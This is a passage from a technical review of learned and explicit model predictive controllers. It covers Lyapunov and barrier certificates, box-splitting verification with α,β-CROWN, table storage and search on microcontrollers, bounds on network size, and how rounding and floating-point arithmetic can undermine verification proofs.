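where φ is a neural network, M is a trained matrix that always stays invertible, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Whatever the weights, V is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. They also shift the controller's output so that the plant can rest at the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, point out that two earlier methods handled this shift incorrectly, which made their convergence guarantees unsound.

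Only the decrease then remains to be trained and proved. The usual procedure is *counterexample-guided training*:

1. Start with a controller and a function V that roughly work.
2. Search for states where V does not fall.
3. Add those states to the training data and adjust both networks to reduce the violations.
4. When the search finds nothing more, run a verifier on the whole set of states. If it finds a violation, go back to step 3. If it proves that there is none, stop.

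Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that training the controller and the Lyapunov function V together from random weights often fails to converge. They therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear one designed for the plant near its target, then train V for that controller, and only then train both together.

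Many earlier methods ran a slow solver in step 2 of every round. Yang and colleagues instead use a gradient search, which starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. The search is fast enough to repeat throughout training, so the slow verifier has to run only at the end.

An engineer could also leave an existing policy unchanged and train only V. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training with Hard Constraints* that existing policies often fail to reach the required guarantee, and that the engineer then has to retrain them without knowing what to improve. Both approaches need a model of the plant, even if the policy was learned without one, because the check compares V at the current state with V at the predicted next state.

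### Bounding and splitting boxes

Much of this work uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier tries to prove that a condition, such as V(x⁺) < V(x), holds throughout a *box*, a set in which every state variable lies between two limits.

The simplest way to bound a network is to pass intervals through it. In the two-neuron network for the one-state plant, over the box from 2 to 4, the first neuron's output, 0.6x + 1, lies between 2.2 and 3.4, and the second's, 0.6x − 1, lies between 0.2 and 1.4. The command is 1 minus the first output plus the second, so it lies between −2.2 and 0.2. The next state is therefore at most 4.8 + 0.2 = 5. Since the current state may be as low as 2, this bound does not prove that V(x) = |x| falls.

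The true command is −1 everywhere in the box. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 2 with the second neuron's output at x = 4. Smaller boxes reduce this error. If the program keeps halving every box that fails, it proves the decrease for every x from 2 to 4 with 14 boxes.

α,β-CROWN gets tighter bounds by carrying formulas in x through the network instead of intervals. In the same box both neurons are on, the terms in x cancel, and the command is exactly −1. The change in V is then 0.2x − 1, which is at most −0.2, so a single box is enough.

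When a neuron could be on or off within the box, the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines. In the box from 1 to 3, the second neuron's input z runs from −0.4 to 0.8. The upper line, (2/3)(z + 0.4), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line gives x⁺ ≤ x − 0.4 and the lower line gives x⁺ > 0, so V falls throughout this box too. Similar lines exist for sines, products and smooth activations, so the method can also handle nonlinear plants and networks that have no regions to list.

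The whole check then runs as follows:

1. Search for a violation with gradients. If there is one, the condition is false.
2. Bound the condition over the whole box. If the bound is good enough, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and bound the condition on each half.
4. Discard the halves that pass, cut the others again, and continue until no box is left or the time runs out.

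The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The program can cut a box along its longest side, or along the side whose length times the slope of the bound is greatest. The second choice often works better. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

A region list has to include every activation region, even where V falls steeply. Boxes can be large there and need to be small only where the margin is thin. The box from 1 to 3 covers parts of two activation regions, and in a larger network one box can cover many more. With interval bounds, a box starting at x = 2 can be 0.33 wide, but one starting at 4.9, close to the limit of the region of attraction, has to be narrower than 0.011. However, the bounds inside a box are conservative, whereas a region's formula is exact. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the dimension, since halving every side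 of an eight-dimensional box gives 256 smaller ones.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli combine boxes with the mixed-integer programs of the previous section. In each box they enclose the plant's nonlinear dynamics between two affine functions but encode the ReLUs exactly.

The margin always vanishes at the target, where V cannot fall any further. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and note that the proof then does not establish convergence to the target itself. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also covers this neighbourhood, for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. It uses the solver dReal to check the Lyapunov conditions away from the target, and the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop to prove stability close to it.

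### From a box to a region of attraction

As in the proofs from a table, a box in which V falls is not yet a region of attraction. Earlier methods required V to fall in the whole box but certified only the largest set V(x) < c that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues use a weaker condition. For every state x in the box, either

- V(x) is at least ρ, or
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box.

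The states in the box with V(x) < ρ then form an invariant set, and all converge to the target. Yang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with the loop x⁺ = 0.9x, where x has two entries between −1 and 1 and V is the squared distance from the target. Their method certifies the whole box, which has an area of 4, while the older method certifies a circle with an area of 3.14.

For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, training worked only under the weaker condition. The gradient search always found violations of the older condition, which required V to fall even at states outside any region the method could certify.

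The same verifier can prove safety without convergence. A *barrier certificate* is a function h that is zero or positive exactly on a chosen safe set. In continuous time, Li and colleagues' tutorial requires that h never fall faster than the rate αh, for some positive α. This limit shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set, so the state can move towards the edge but cannot cross it. Over a box, the condition is that at every state x, either h(x) is negative or h falls no faster than αh(x).

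### Making training suit the verifier

Yang and colleagues verified a pendulum in 33 seconds and the planar quadrotor, which has six states, in 1.1 hours. Their hardest case, which took 8.9 hours, was a quadrotor that senses its surroundings only through six lidar rays. Another network estimates the state from these measurements, so the proof covers eight dimensions, four for the state and four for the estimation error.

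These times are long partly because counterexample-guided training only removes violations at individual states. The bounds over boxes can remain loose, and the verifier then has to split many boxes. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses boxes as training data and reduces an upper bound on the violation in each. After every pass through the data, the program splits the boxes on which it cannot yet prove the condition. Another term in the training objective rewards a large region of attraction, because otherwise the networks could meet the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

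The following table compares the two methods. The shares are certified volumes divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues searched.

| Plant | Dimensions | Time, Yang and colleagues | Share certified | Time, Shi and colleagues | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 41% | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 51% | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 27% | 5.3 s | 52% |
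| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The shares in the last rows are small partly because even the largest ball that fits in an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it. The certified volume in the last row is 164 times larger, but in eight dimensions that makes the region only about 1.9 times wider in each direction.

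Training for the lidar quadrotor began with 44,032 boxes and ended two hours later with 20 million, 94% of them already proved. The final verification still examined 2.7 billion boxes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, has handled only low-dimensional plants, and that verification may fail entirely for a plant with too many dimensions.

Li and colleagues' 2025 method works in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound the slope of V multiplied by the plant's rate of change. Products are hard to enclose between straight lines, so the proofs get harder. The training makes up for some of this by choosing states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and by enlarging the box whenever converging trajectories leave it. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the plant:

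| Plant | States | Strongest result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six two-state test cases | 2 | full proof | under 4 s each |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | full proof | 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | proof that the state never leaves a certain set | 58 h |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | over a million simulated runs converged | no proof |

dReal needed between 114 and 39,265 seconds for the two-state cases and returned no result for the cart. The cart's certified region was more than 300 times larger than the one Li and colleagues obtained with Shi and colleagues' method, which succeeded in only one of five training runs on that plant.

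They also tested controllers from the first stage of training, before any counterexample-guided refinement. For both the cart and the planar quadrotor, all of these controllers passed the test with simulated trajectories, but the gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition in every one. For the 12-state quadrotor, the search often still found violations after refinement, so the million successful runs are weaker evidence than they might seem.

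### Plants with random disturbances

When random noise acts on the plant, V may rise by chance, so a proof can only require it to fall on average. Kong and colleagues certify the probability that the state reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe set. Their certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at the starting states and at least β in the unsafe set, and falls on average until the state reaches the goal. V therefore has at most a 1/β chance of reaching β before the state reaches the goal. The probability of success is at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least 95%.

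The average change depends on second derivatives of V, so the certificate has to be a smooth network. Kong and colleagues train it on bounds over boxes, much as Shi and colleagues do, and once the training loss reaches zero the proof is complete. To measure how the method scales, they used geometric Brownian motion, a random process that keeps the same structure for any number of states. The target was always 95%:

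| States | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min |
| 4 | 61,228 | 1.2 h |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h |

Kong and colleagues put the practical limit at around five dimensions. A method they used for comparison ran out of memory at three. When they trained a controller along with the certificate, the largest plants had three states. One of these, a model of the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, took 23 hours. The limit of five is not directly comparable with the eight dimensions of the lidar quadrotor, because the condition is harder to bound and they used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

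Their alternative method checks random states instead of boxes. It took 94 seconds to check a million samples in ten dimensions. With at most a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the conditions hold on all but 0.013% of the states, weighted by the sampling distribution. But the bound on the probability of success follows only if the conditions also hold on the remaining states, which nobody has checked.

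### Copying the structure of explicit MPC

For linear plants, engineers can make the certificate easier to find by giving the network the form of the MPC's cost. The optimal cost J is convex and piecewise quadratic over the critical regions. He, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate dynamic programming for constrained linear systems*, approximate it with a network of the same kind:

Ĵ(x) = xᵀPx + Σ rᵢ ReLU(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ)².

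The matrix P comes from the Riccati equation for the plant without limits. All bᵢ are negative, so every neuron is off near the target and the cost is exact there. No rᵢ is negative, which makes Ĵ convex. At each step the controller chooses the command that minimises the running cost plus Ĵ at the next state, so it is an MPC with a horizon of one.

The one-state plant with running cost x² + u² shows why this form fits. Up to |x| = 1.88, the optimal cost is

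1.95x² + 2.95 ReLU(0.79x − 1)² + 2.95 ReLU(−0.79x − 1)².

The extra terms switch on where the best command without limits, −0.79x, would exceed them.

He and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if the relative error of Ĵ is at most ζ everywhere and

(1 − ζ²)/ζ > 2 · max Ĵ(x)/(xᵀQx).

In an example with two states and 15 neurons, ζ was 0.188. The left side of the condition is then 5.13 and the right side 4.90, so the condition holds, but an error of 0.20 would have been too large. The bound on ζ assumes that every overlap between a critical region and a region of the network contains a sample, and confirming this requires lists of both kinds of region.

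On a row of oscillating masses with eight states, their controller needed about an eighth of the computing time of online MPC, and its total cost was 8% higher. A network that imitated the MPC's commands directly was slightly faster, but its cost was 40% higher because the state fluctuated near the target.

This design needs an MPC to supply the training data. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do without one, using structured networks for nonlinear plants. One of their certificates is a convex function plus a small convex term. Another is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G scales distances by a factor between μ and ν. V then lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, so it is positive by construction. The same bounds limit the shape of the certified region, because the farthest point on the edge of a set V(x) < c can be at most ν/μ times as far from the target as the nearest. They tested both designs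 on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle and found the one based on G particularly effective, although the squared terms in V make the mixed-integer programs harder to solve.

### Why a failed certificate does not show instability

A verifier can fail on a stable loop because its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time. On Shi and colleagues' lidar quadrotor, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours when it started from a single box, but it proved the same networks stable in 0.8 hours when it started from the boxes saved during training.

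Even a genuine counterexample may only mean that V is the wrong function. Consider the loop x₁⁺ = 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0, which reaches the target from any state in at most two steps. If V is the squared distance x₁² + x₂², it rises from 1 to 4 when the state moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0), and a verifier will correctly report this as a counterexample. If V is x₁² + 5x₂² instead, it falls from 5 to 4 on the same step and also falls from every other state except the target.

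The edge of a certified region is not evidence that the system is unstable beyond it. Yang and colleagues certified larger regions for controllers and Lyapunov functions that others had trained by changing only the certification condition. For the iron ball, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* reports that V also decreases at states outside the certified region.

Proving that a loop does not converge requires different evidence, such as a state where the plant stays forever, like x = 5 in the one-state example. Abate notes that there has been much less research on conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient than on conditions that are only sufficient. When a policy fails verification, the practical choices are to try another V, give the verifier more time, or retrain the controller.

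## What do limits on memory, run time and size become for a network?

The processor's memory and run-time limits restrict how many layers and neurons a neural network can have, and the engineer chooses these numbers before training. With explicit MPC, the engineer learns the table's size only after computing it. The table is exact whatever its size, but a network of the chosen size may be too inaccurate to certify. A theorem now gives a sufficient network size in advance, but these sizes are far too large to build. In practice, engineers train a small network and check it afterwards.

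### Storing and searching a table

A region table contains the hyperplanes that separate the regions and the formulas that apply inside them. Neighbouring regions share hyperplanes, and several regions can have the same formula, so Karg and Lucia count each only once. With n states and m commands, the table needs

h(n + 1) + f(nm + m) numbers,

where h is the number of different hyperplanes and f the number of different formulas. Regions often share a formula because their plans differ only in later steps, which the controller never applies.

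Haimovich, Seron and colleagues, in *A Neural Approximation to the Explicit Solution of Constrained Linear MPC*, merged regions that share a formula. For a double integrator with a horizon of ten, 201 regions had only 93 different formulas. A merged region need not be convex, so a single list of inequalities may no longer describe it. They therefore trained a network to pick the formula, with one output neuron for each. A single output giving the region's number would pass through 2 and 3 between regions 1 and 4 and select the wrong formulas. The network grows with the number of formulas, and they acknowledged that newer approximate methods could outperform it.

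*A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data* (Maddalena, Moraes and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers can also drop regions. If they know which states the plant can start in, they can sometimes prove that the closed loop never enters certain regions, and then delete them. Other methods delete regions that the loop may enter and use interpolation or a backup law there.

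The processor also has to find the region that contains the current state. The simplest method, sequential search, tests the regions one after another. Starting from the previous region shortens the average search but not necessarily the worst case, because a new target or a disturbance can move the state a long way in one step.

Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad (2002), in *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree*, arrange the hyperplanes as a tree instead. At each node, the processor checks on which side of one hyperplane the state lies and follows the matching branch. It stops as soon as only one formula remains, even if several regions are still possible. For a plant with four states and 213 regions, they compared the tree with a sequential search and with a method that uses the optimal cost to identify the region:

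| | Sequential search | Search using the optimal cost | Binary search tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 9,740 | 1,065 | 1,615 |
| Stored pointers | none | none | 2,945 |
| Operations in the worst case | 20,668 | 3,489 | 116 |

The tree has 12 levels. Each level takes four multiplications, four additions and a comparison, so all 12 take 108 operations, and the formula takes another eight. A perfectly balanced tree could separate 213 regions in eight levels. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of regions, so doubling that number adds only one or two levels.

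Building this tree took less than a minute. For larger tables, preparation time or memory can become prohibitive, so Bayat, Johansen and Jalali (2011) modified the method in *Flexible Piecewise Function Evaluation Methods With Application to Explicit Model Predictive Control*.

### A table on a five-dollar chip

Adhau, Dani and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives*, put explicit MPC on an 8-bit microcontroller that costs five dollars. The chip controlled the speed of a motor simulated on a connected computer. Its command depends on six values, among them the motor's speed, an estimated disturbance and the desired speed. The chip has 32.77 kilobytes of program memory, which holds both the table and the code:

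| Horizon | Regions | Program memory used | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 13 | 15.94 kB | 49% |
| 3 steps | 59 | 30.01 kB | 92% |
| more than 3 steps | not reported | does not fit | over 100% |

The 46 extra regions take about 14 kilobytes, or about 0.3 kilobytes each. The code and other fixed parts therefore take roughly 12 kilobytes. At a horizon of three, the chip has room for only about nine more regions.

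Both controllers performed almost equally well, so Adhau and colleagues recommend the shorter horizon. They used a sequential search and stored the inequalities region by region. Storing each shared hyperplane only once might leave enough memory for a longer horizon.

### Timing an online solver

The main alternative to both tables and networks is a solver that runs on the machine itself. It stores the matrices of the optimisation problem and no regions, so memory is rarely an obstacle, but it is difficult to prove that the solver always finishes in time.

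Many controllers use an *active-set* solver, which searches for the active constraints by trial and correction. A common version works as follows:

1. Treat the constraints in a working set as equations, and solve for the plan and the multipliers.
2. If a multiplier is negative, remove its constraint from the set. Otherwise, if the plan violates a constraint, add that constraint.
3. Repeat until neither happens.

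In theory, the number of repetitions can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, although it is usually much smaller. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) shows how to compute the exact maximum for a given controller. The method follows the solver for all states at once and splits the set of states wherever the solver's next decision depends on the state. The boundaries between the resulting regions are linear or, for some versions of the solver, quadratic. The solver goes through the same sequence of working sets for every state in a final region, so the longest sequence across all regions gives the worst case.

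In the one-state example, suppose the solver starts with an empty working set. It computes u = −0.6x and stops after one iteration if |x| is at most 5/3. Otherwise it adds the limit that this command violates and stops after the second iteration, so no state needs more than two.

The final working set determines the formula, so this partition is at least as fine as the critical regions, and the engineer has to list at least as many regions as for explicit MPC. But a design computer does that work, and the machine never has to store the list.

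An analysis based on the code and a model of the hardware gives a safe but often pessimistic bound on the run time in seconds, while ordinary timing tests can miss the slowest case. In *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023) time the controller on the real processor at one state from each region, the approach later used on the nano-quadcopters. They prove that one state per region is enough, because all states in a region produce the same sequence of instructions and memory accesses.

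The result is exact if the processor starts every call in the same known state and nothing interrupts the solver. On simple processors, engineers can meet a weaker version of the first requirement by clearing the caches and the instruction pipeline before each timing test. The slowest measured time is then a safe upper bound.

The iteration count also assumes exact arithmetic. *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022) points out that rounding can add iterations or even make the solver cycle forever, although double precision may be accurate enough. Its method treats numerical errors as extra parameters, partitions the enlarged space and projects the regions back onto the states.

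### A fixed amount of arithmetic

An ordinary network needs neither a region search nor a variable number of iterations. Its arithmetic is the same for every state. By Karg and Lucia's count, a network with L layers of M neurons stores

(n + 1)M + (L − 1)(M + 1)M + (M + 1)m numbers.

A network with four states as inputs, one command as output and three hidden layers of eight neurons has 193 numbers to store. Of these, 168 are weights, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition. With 24 comparisons for the ReLUs, the network needs 360 operations per evaluation.

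Tøndel and colleagues' tree needs only 116 operations for its four-state plant, so a network is not always faster than a table. But the tree stores 1,615 numbers and 2,945 pointers, many times more than this network stores. A network this small might not imitate that plant's control law accurately, however. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its memory and arithmetic.

Timing a network is also simpler than timing an online solver. If the code takes the same time whether a neuron is on or off, the engineer has only one execution path to measure and doesn't need a list of regions to do so.

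### A table of chosen size

Maddalena and colleagues combine a trained network with a region table whose maximum size the engineer chooses. Their network first turns the state into a vector y = Fx + f. The next layer solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖Lz + y‖² + ε‖z‖², subject to z ≥ 0.

Another affine layer turns z into a command, and a last step brings the command within its limits. Training adjusts F, f, L and the weights of the other affine layer.

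This layer resembles MPC because an MPC problem's multipliers solve the same kind of problem, in which each unknown must be zero or positive. Maddalena and colleagues prove that, with enough entries in z, the network can exactly reproduce any linear MPC with a quadratic cost. Fewer entries give a simpler, approximate law. Each entry is either zero or positive, so six entries allow at most 2⁶ = 64 regions. After training, the engineer computes these regions and stores them like any explicit MPC law.

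They tested the method on a model of a power converter with four states and three commands. The exact MPC had a horizon of ten, and they used 5,000 of its commands for training. They trained ten networks for each layer size from one to seven entries, and only the two largest sizes met the limits on the steady-state error:

| Controller | Regions | Storage | Longest computing time | Steady-state error |
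|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 2,337 | 518 kB | 12.9 ms | 0% |
| Network with 7 entries | 107 | 34 kB | 2.1 ms | 0.59% |
| Network with 6 entries | 56 | 17 kB | 1.5 ms | 1.25% |

The smallest acceptable table needs 97% less memory than the exact one. But it is too slow for the converter, because the design assumes a new command every 0.067 milliseconds and the measured time is more than 20 times longer. Maddalena and colleagues suggest faster look-up methods, such as search trees, as the next step.

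The steady-state error arises because the learned law differs slightly from the MPC near the target. Switching to the linear controller there would remove the error. The paper also explains how existing optimisation methods can check the closed loop's stability, but its evidence for the converter consists of simulations.

### Storing formulas without regions

A *lattice* representation reproduces the law from its formulas alone. It combines them with maximum and minimum operations, so the processor doesn't need to know which region contains the state. The law of the one-state example becomes

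u = max(−1, min(1, −0.6x)).

This expression contains three affine formulas, or six numbers, and a record of how to combine them. The full table stores ten numbers.

For larger plants, the right combination is hard to find. The older exact method starts from the finished table and subdivides its regions until no two formulas change order inside a piece. Xu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Free Approximation of Explicit Linear MPC Through Lattice Piecewise Affine Expression*, report that this method was already impractical for a plant with four states and 890 regions.

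One method avoids the table by solving the MPC problem at sample states. The active constraints at each sample give the formula that applies around it. The method combines these formulas into two expressions, one a maximum of minima and the other a minimum of maxima. Under certain conditions, the MPC's command is always at least the first and at most the second, so where the two agree, both equal the exact law.

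Without these conditions, the two expressions can agree everywhere and still be wrong. If the samples in the one-state example include none below −5/3, both expressions reduce to max(−1, −0.6x), which gives a command greater than the limit of 1 when x is below −5/3. Xu and colleagues also check the agreement statistically, so their guarantee of zero error is weaker than a proof over every state.

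Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, consider a broader class of networks. In an *implicit network*, the hidden values η appear on both sides of an equation:

η = φ(Wη + Ux + b), u = Kx + Vη + d,

where φ is the activation function. An ordinary layered network is a special case. They prove that implicit networks can represent every continuous piecewise affine controller with finitely many regions, because ReLU networks can. Unlike Karg and Lucia's theorem, theirs gives no bound on the number of neurons, so it doesn't help an engineer set a memory limit. *Feasibility certificates for DeePC* (2026) applies the implicit form to a predictive controller that uses recorded data in place of a plant model, and writes the solution of its quadratic program as such a network.

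If W contains loops, the processor must solve the equation by iteration, so the run time is no longer automatically fixed. In Calafiore and El Ghaoui's example with two hidden values, each iteration at least halves the error. This guarantees an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰ within 34 iterations for states between −1 and 1, and their tests needed at most 25. An engineer can set such a bound without listing regions, but each command takes many passes instead of one.

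### How large must a network be?

Li and You prove a sufficient network size for a linear MPC with limits on its commands. When the MPC's command is at a limit, even a tiny error could push the network's command beyond it. They therefore first move the training commands slightly inside the limits, by enough to absorb the error. They do this before training, so it adds no work for the processor.

Fabiani and Goulart bound the effect of the error δ on the loop using one Lipschitz constant for the optimal cost J. This gives a final set whose cost level is proportional to δ. Since the cost grows roughly with the square of the distance, the width of that set shrinks only in proportion to √δ.

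But J is almost flat near the target. Li and You prove that

|J(x) − J(y)| ≤ c · max(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖

for some constant c, so the permitted slope shrinks with the distance from the target. The final cost level is then proportional to δ², and the width of the set to δ itself. The one-state example behaves in the same way, with a final set of |x| ≤ 2.5δ.

For the size, they apply a general theorem on approximation by ReLU networks. The engineer picks two whole numbers, p and q, that satisfy

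p²q² log₃(p + 2) ≥ (524 √(nm) · κRL/δ)ⁿ.

Here n is the number of states and m the number of commands. R is the radius of the starting set, L is the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law and δ is the permitted error. The ratio κ compares the largest permitted command with the radius of the largest ball around zero that fits inside the limits, and equals 1 for a single command with symmetric limits. A sufficient network has

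width m · 3ⁿ⁺³ · max(n⌊p^(1/n)⌋, p + 2) and depth 11q + 19 + 2n,

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down.

In these formulas, the number of states n appears in the exponent, and the number of critical regions doesn't appear at all. At a fixed width, halving the permitted error multiplies q, and so roughly the depth, by 2^(n/2), which is 2 for two states and 64 for twelve. Halving the steepness L of the MPC law has the same effect as doubling the tolerance δ, because L and δ enter the formulas only through the ratio L/δ.

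Li and You calculated the size of a network that would replace a table of 115 critical regions for a double integrator with a horizon of ten. The largest error their theorem permits is 0.0078, for commands between −1 and 1, which makes the right side of the inequality 2.16 × 10¹². Choosing q = 200 requires p = 2,740, which gives a depth of 2,223 and a width of about 666,000. The network would have about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At four bytes each, they would fill about four million gigabytes.

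They then trained a network with three layers of eight neurons, which has 177 parameters. They used a mixed-integer program to prove that the network's command differs from the adjusted training target by at most 0.000014 and stays within the limits. Including the adjustment, the error relative to the MPC is at most 0.0009, so the stability guarantee applies. Every trajectory from the starting set converges to a set with 1% of the starting set's area. For the same error, the older argument gives a set about 2.6 times as wide.

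In 60 simulations, the state entered the smaller set within nine steps and continued to the target, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The two sizes differ because the general theorem has to cover every continuous function with the same Lipschitz constant. It doesn't use the fact that this law has only 115 affine pieces, or that the MPC's command is at a limit in 72% of the starting set. Training might also fail to find the weights, as with Karg and Lucia's theorem.

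### Allowing larger errors far from the target

A smaller final set requires a smaller δ, which quickly increases the size bound. Li and You reduce this growth by requiring high accuracy only near the target. Farther out, the permitted error rises in proportion to the distance, up to a fixed maximum. They stretch the network's input near the target and shrink its output there, so a uniform accuracy requirement on the network gives this varying accuracy. As the final set shrinks, the size bound then grows as a power of the logarithm of 1/δ instead of a power of 1/δ.

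The test case for this idea was a row of oscillating masses with twelve states and three commands, for which computing the table is impractical. When the goal is to reach a ball of radius 0.001 around the target, the right side of the size inequality falls from about 10¹⁰⁴ to 10⁷⁷, though neither number is useful as a memory limit.

The scaling worked well in simulation. Li and You trained networks of 77,187 parameters with and without it. For this target, the ordinary network came to rest about 0.0009 from zero and the scaled one about 0.00000035. The scaled network was less accurate far from zero, where its largest error was 0.18, compared with 0.008 for the ordinary network. Its error met the required bound at 99.4% of 300,000 test states, so the test supports the design but does not certify it.

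The scaling also makes a later proof harder. The scaling uses the distance from the target and the logarithm of that distance, so the complete controller is no longer piecewise affine, even though the network inside it is. A mixed-integer program would need additional bounds for those functions.

### Setting limits before and after training

An engineer can set memory and run-time limits before training, but at present has to establish accuracy afterwards. If the code again takes 12 kilobytes on the microcontroller used by Adhau and colleagues, about 20.8 kilobytes remain for the network, enough for 5,200 four-byte numbers. A network with six inputs, one command and three layers of 48 neurons needs 5,089, so it would fit, although the same chip could not hold the explicit controller's table for a horizon of four.

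That network has 144 neurons, about twice as many as the largest that Fabiani and Goulart checked. Since checking time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even a five-dollar chip may hold a network too large to verify. Run time could also be the tighter limit, because each command would take about 10,000 operations on an 8-bit processor. The engineer therefore has to choose a network small enough both to run on the chip and to be verified.

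If a network fails the check, adding neurons may improve its accuracy but also makes the next check harder. Li and You suggest changing the training first. For the double integrator, they minimised a smooth version of the largest error, because the certificate depends on the error at the worst state, not the average error. They also propose building known parts of the MPC law into the network. A direct linear term would reproduce the law near the target, so the neurons would only have to learn the rest, and a clipping layer would keep the command within simple limits. Training could also aim directly at making the cost fall, which requires less than matching the MPC's command everywhere.

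## Does the proof hold for the deployed code and the real machine?

A proof about the modelled closed loop holds for a real machine only if it allows for rounding, model errors and wrong sensor readings. For a piecewise affine controller, engineers can often calculate how much error the proof allows. Rounding usually has the smallest effect of the three, although someone who can choose a network's weights can make its effect large. A correct proof can also concern the wrong property. Researchers proved many properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks before anyone found that these networks can steer an aircraft into a collision.

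### Rounding the numbers in a table

Cheap processors often use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits after the binary point. With five such bits, every number is a multiple of 1/32. In the one-state example, the gain of 0.6 becomes 19/32, or about 0.594, and the border at 5/3 becomes 53/32, or about 1.656. The processor also rounds the measured state. If the multiplication adds no further error, the command is off by at most 0.02. We can treat this error as a disturbance, as in the proofs for imitating networks, and find that every state with |x| < 4.9 still approaches the interval |x| ≤ 0.05.

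The rounded table is no longer continuous. At its stored border, the middle row gives −0.983 and the outer row gives −1, so a state that rounding moves across the border gets a slightly different command. Knyazev, Zhu and Di Cairano (2015), in *Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis*, bound this effect for tables with any number of states n. Suppose two regions meet at the border hx = c, and every stored number is off by at most ε. The processor can pick the wrong one of the two regions only if hx differs from c by less than

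δ = ε(‖h‖₁ + ‖x‖₁ + nε + 1),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The two exact formulas agree on the border, so close to it they cannot differ by much. With a single command, using the wrong one adds an error of at most

δ · |(Kᵢ − Kⱼ)hᵀ| / ‖h‖²,

where Kᵢ and Kⱼ are the gains of the two regions and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The rounding of the formula itself comes on top. Borders between regions with very different gains therefore need the most precision.

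Knyazev and colleagues tested their bounds on a double integrator with commands between −1 and 1. With five bits after the binary point, the largest error at random states was about 0.1, three times the rounding step. When they tested only states close to particular borders, it reached 0.15. They therefore recommend concentrating such tests near the borders. At six of the ten borders they examined, the error stayed below 0.0001, so an engineer could store those borders with fewer bits. The gains and offsets are worth storing with more bits, because the processor evaluates only one formula per step and the extra precision adds little computing time.

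The bound that uses only the exact table exceeded the actual error by up to 0.9, which makes it nearly useless for a command of this size. A second bound, which also uses the rounded data, exceeded the actual error by at most 0.26.

### Why a network's proof may not cover its arithmetic

Most neural networks run in floating point, where rounding depends on the size of each number and therefore on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A program that spreads a sum over many processor cores may add the numbers in a different order each time it runs.

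Verifiers usually prove a property of the exact network, and some also guard against rounding errors in their own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can be insufficient by finding inputs for which two verifiers gave false guarantees. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended the attack by building sums like the one above into an image classifier, so that their results switch hidden neurons on or off. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Three others were designed to react to the order of the additions, and two misbehaved in at least one of the eight combinations of software, processor and batch size tested.

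Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers. All eight missed the version that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to order. One of the eight was β-CROWN, from the same family as the α,β-CROWN verifier used in many of the Lyapunov proofs for learned controllers. The verifiers' bounds were correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but the processor computed a different function.

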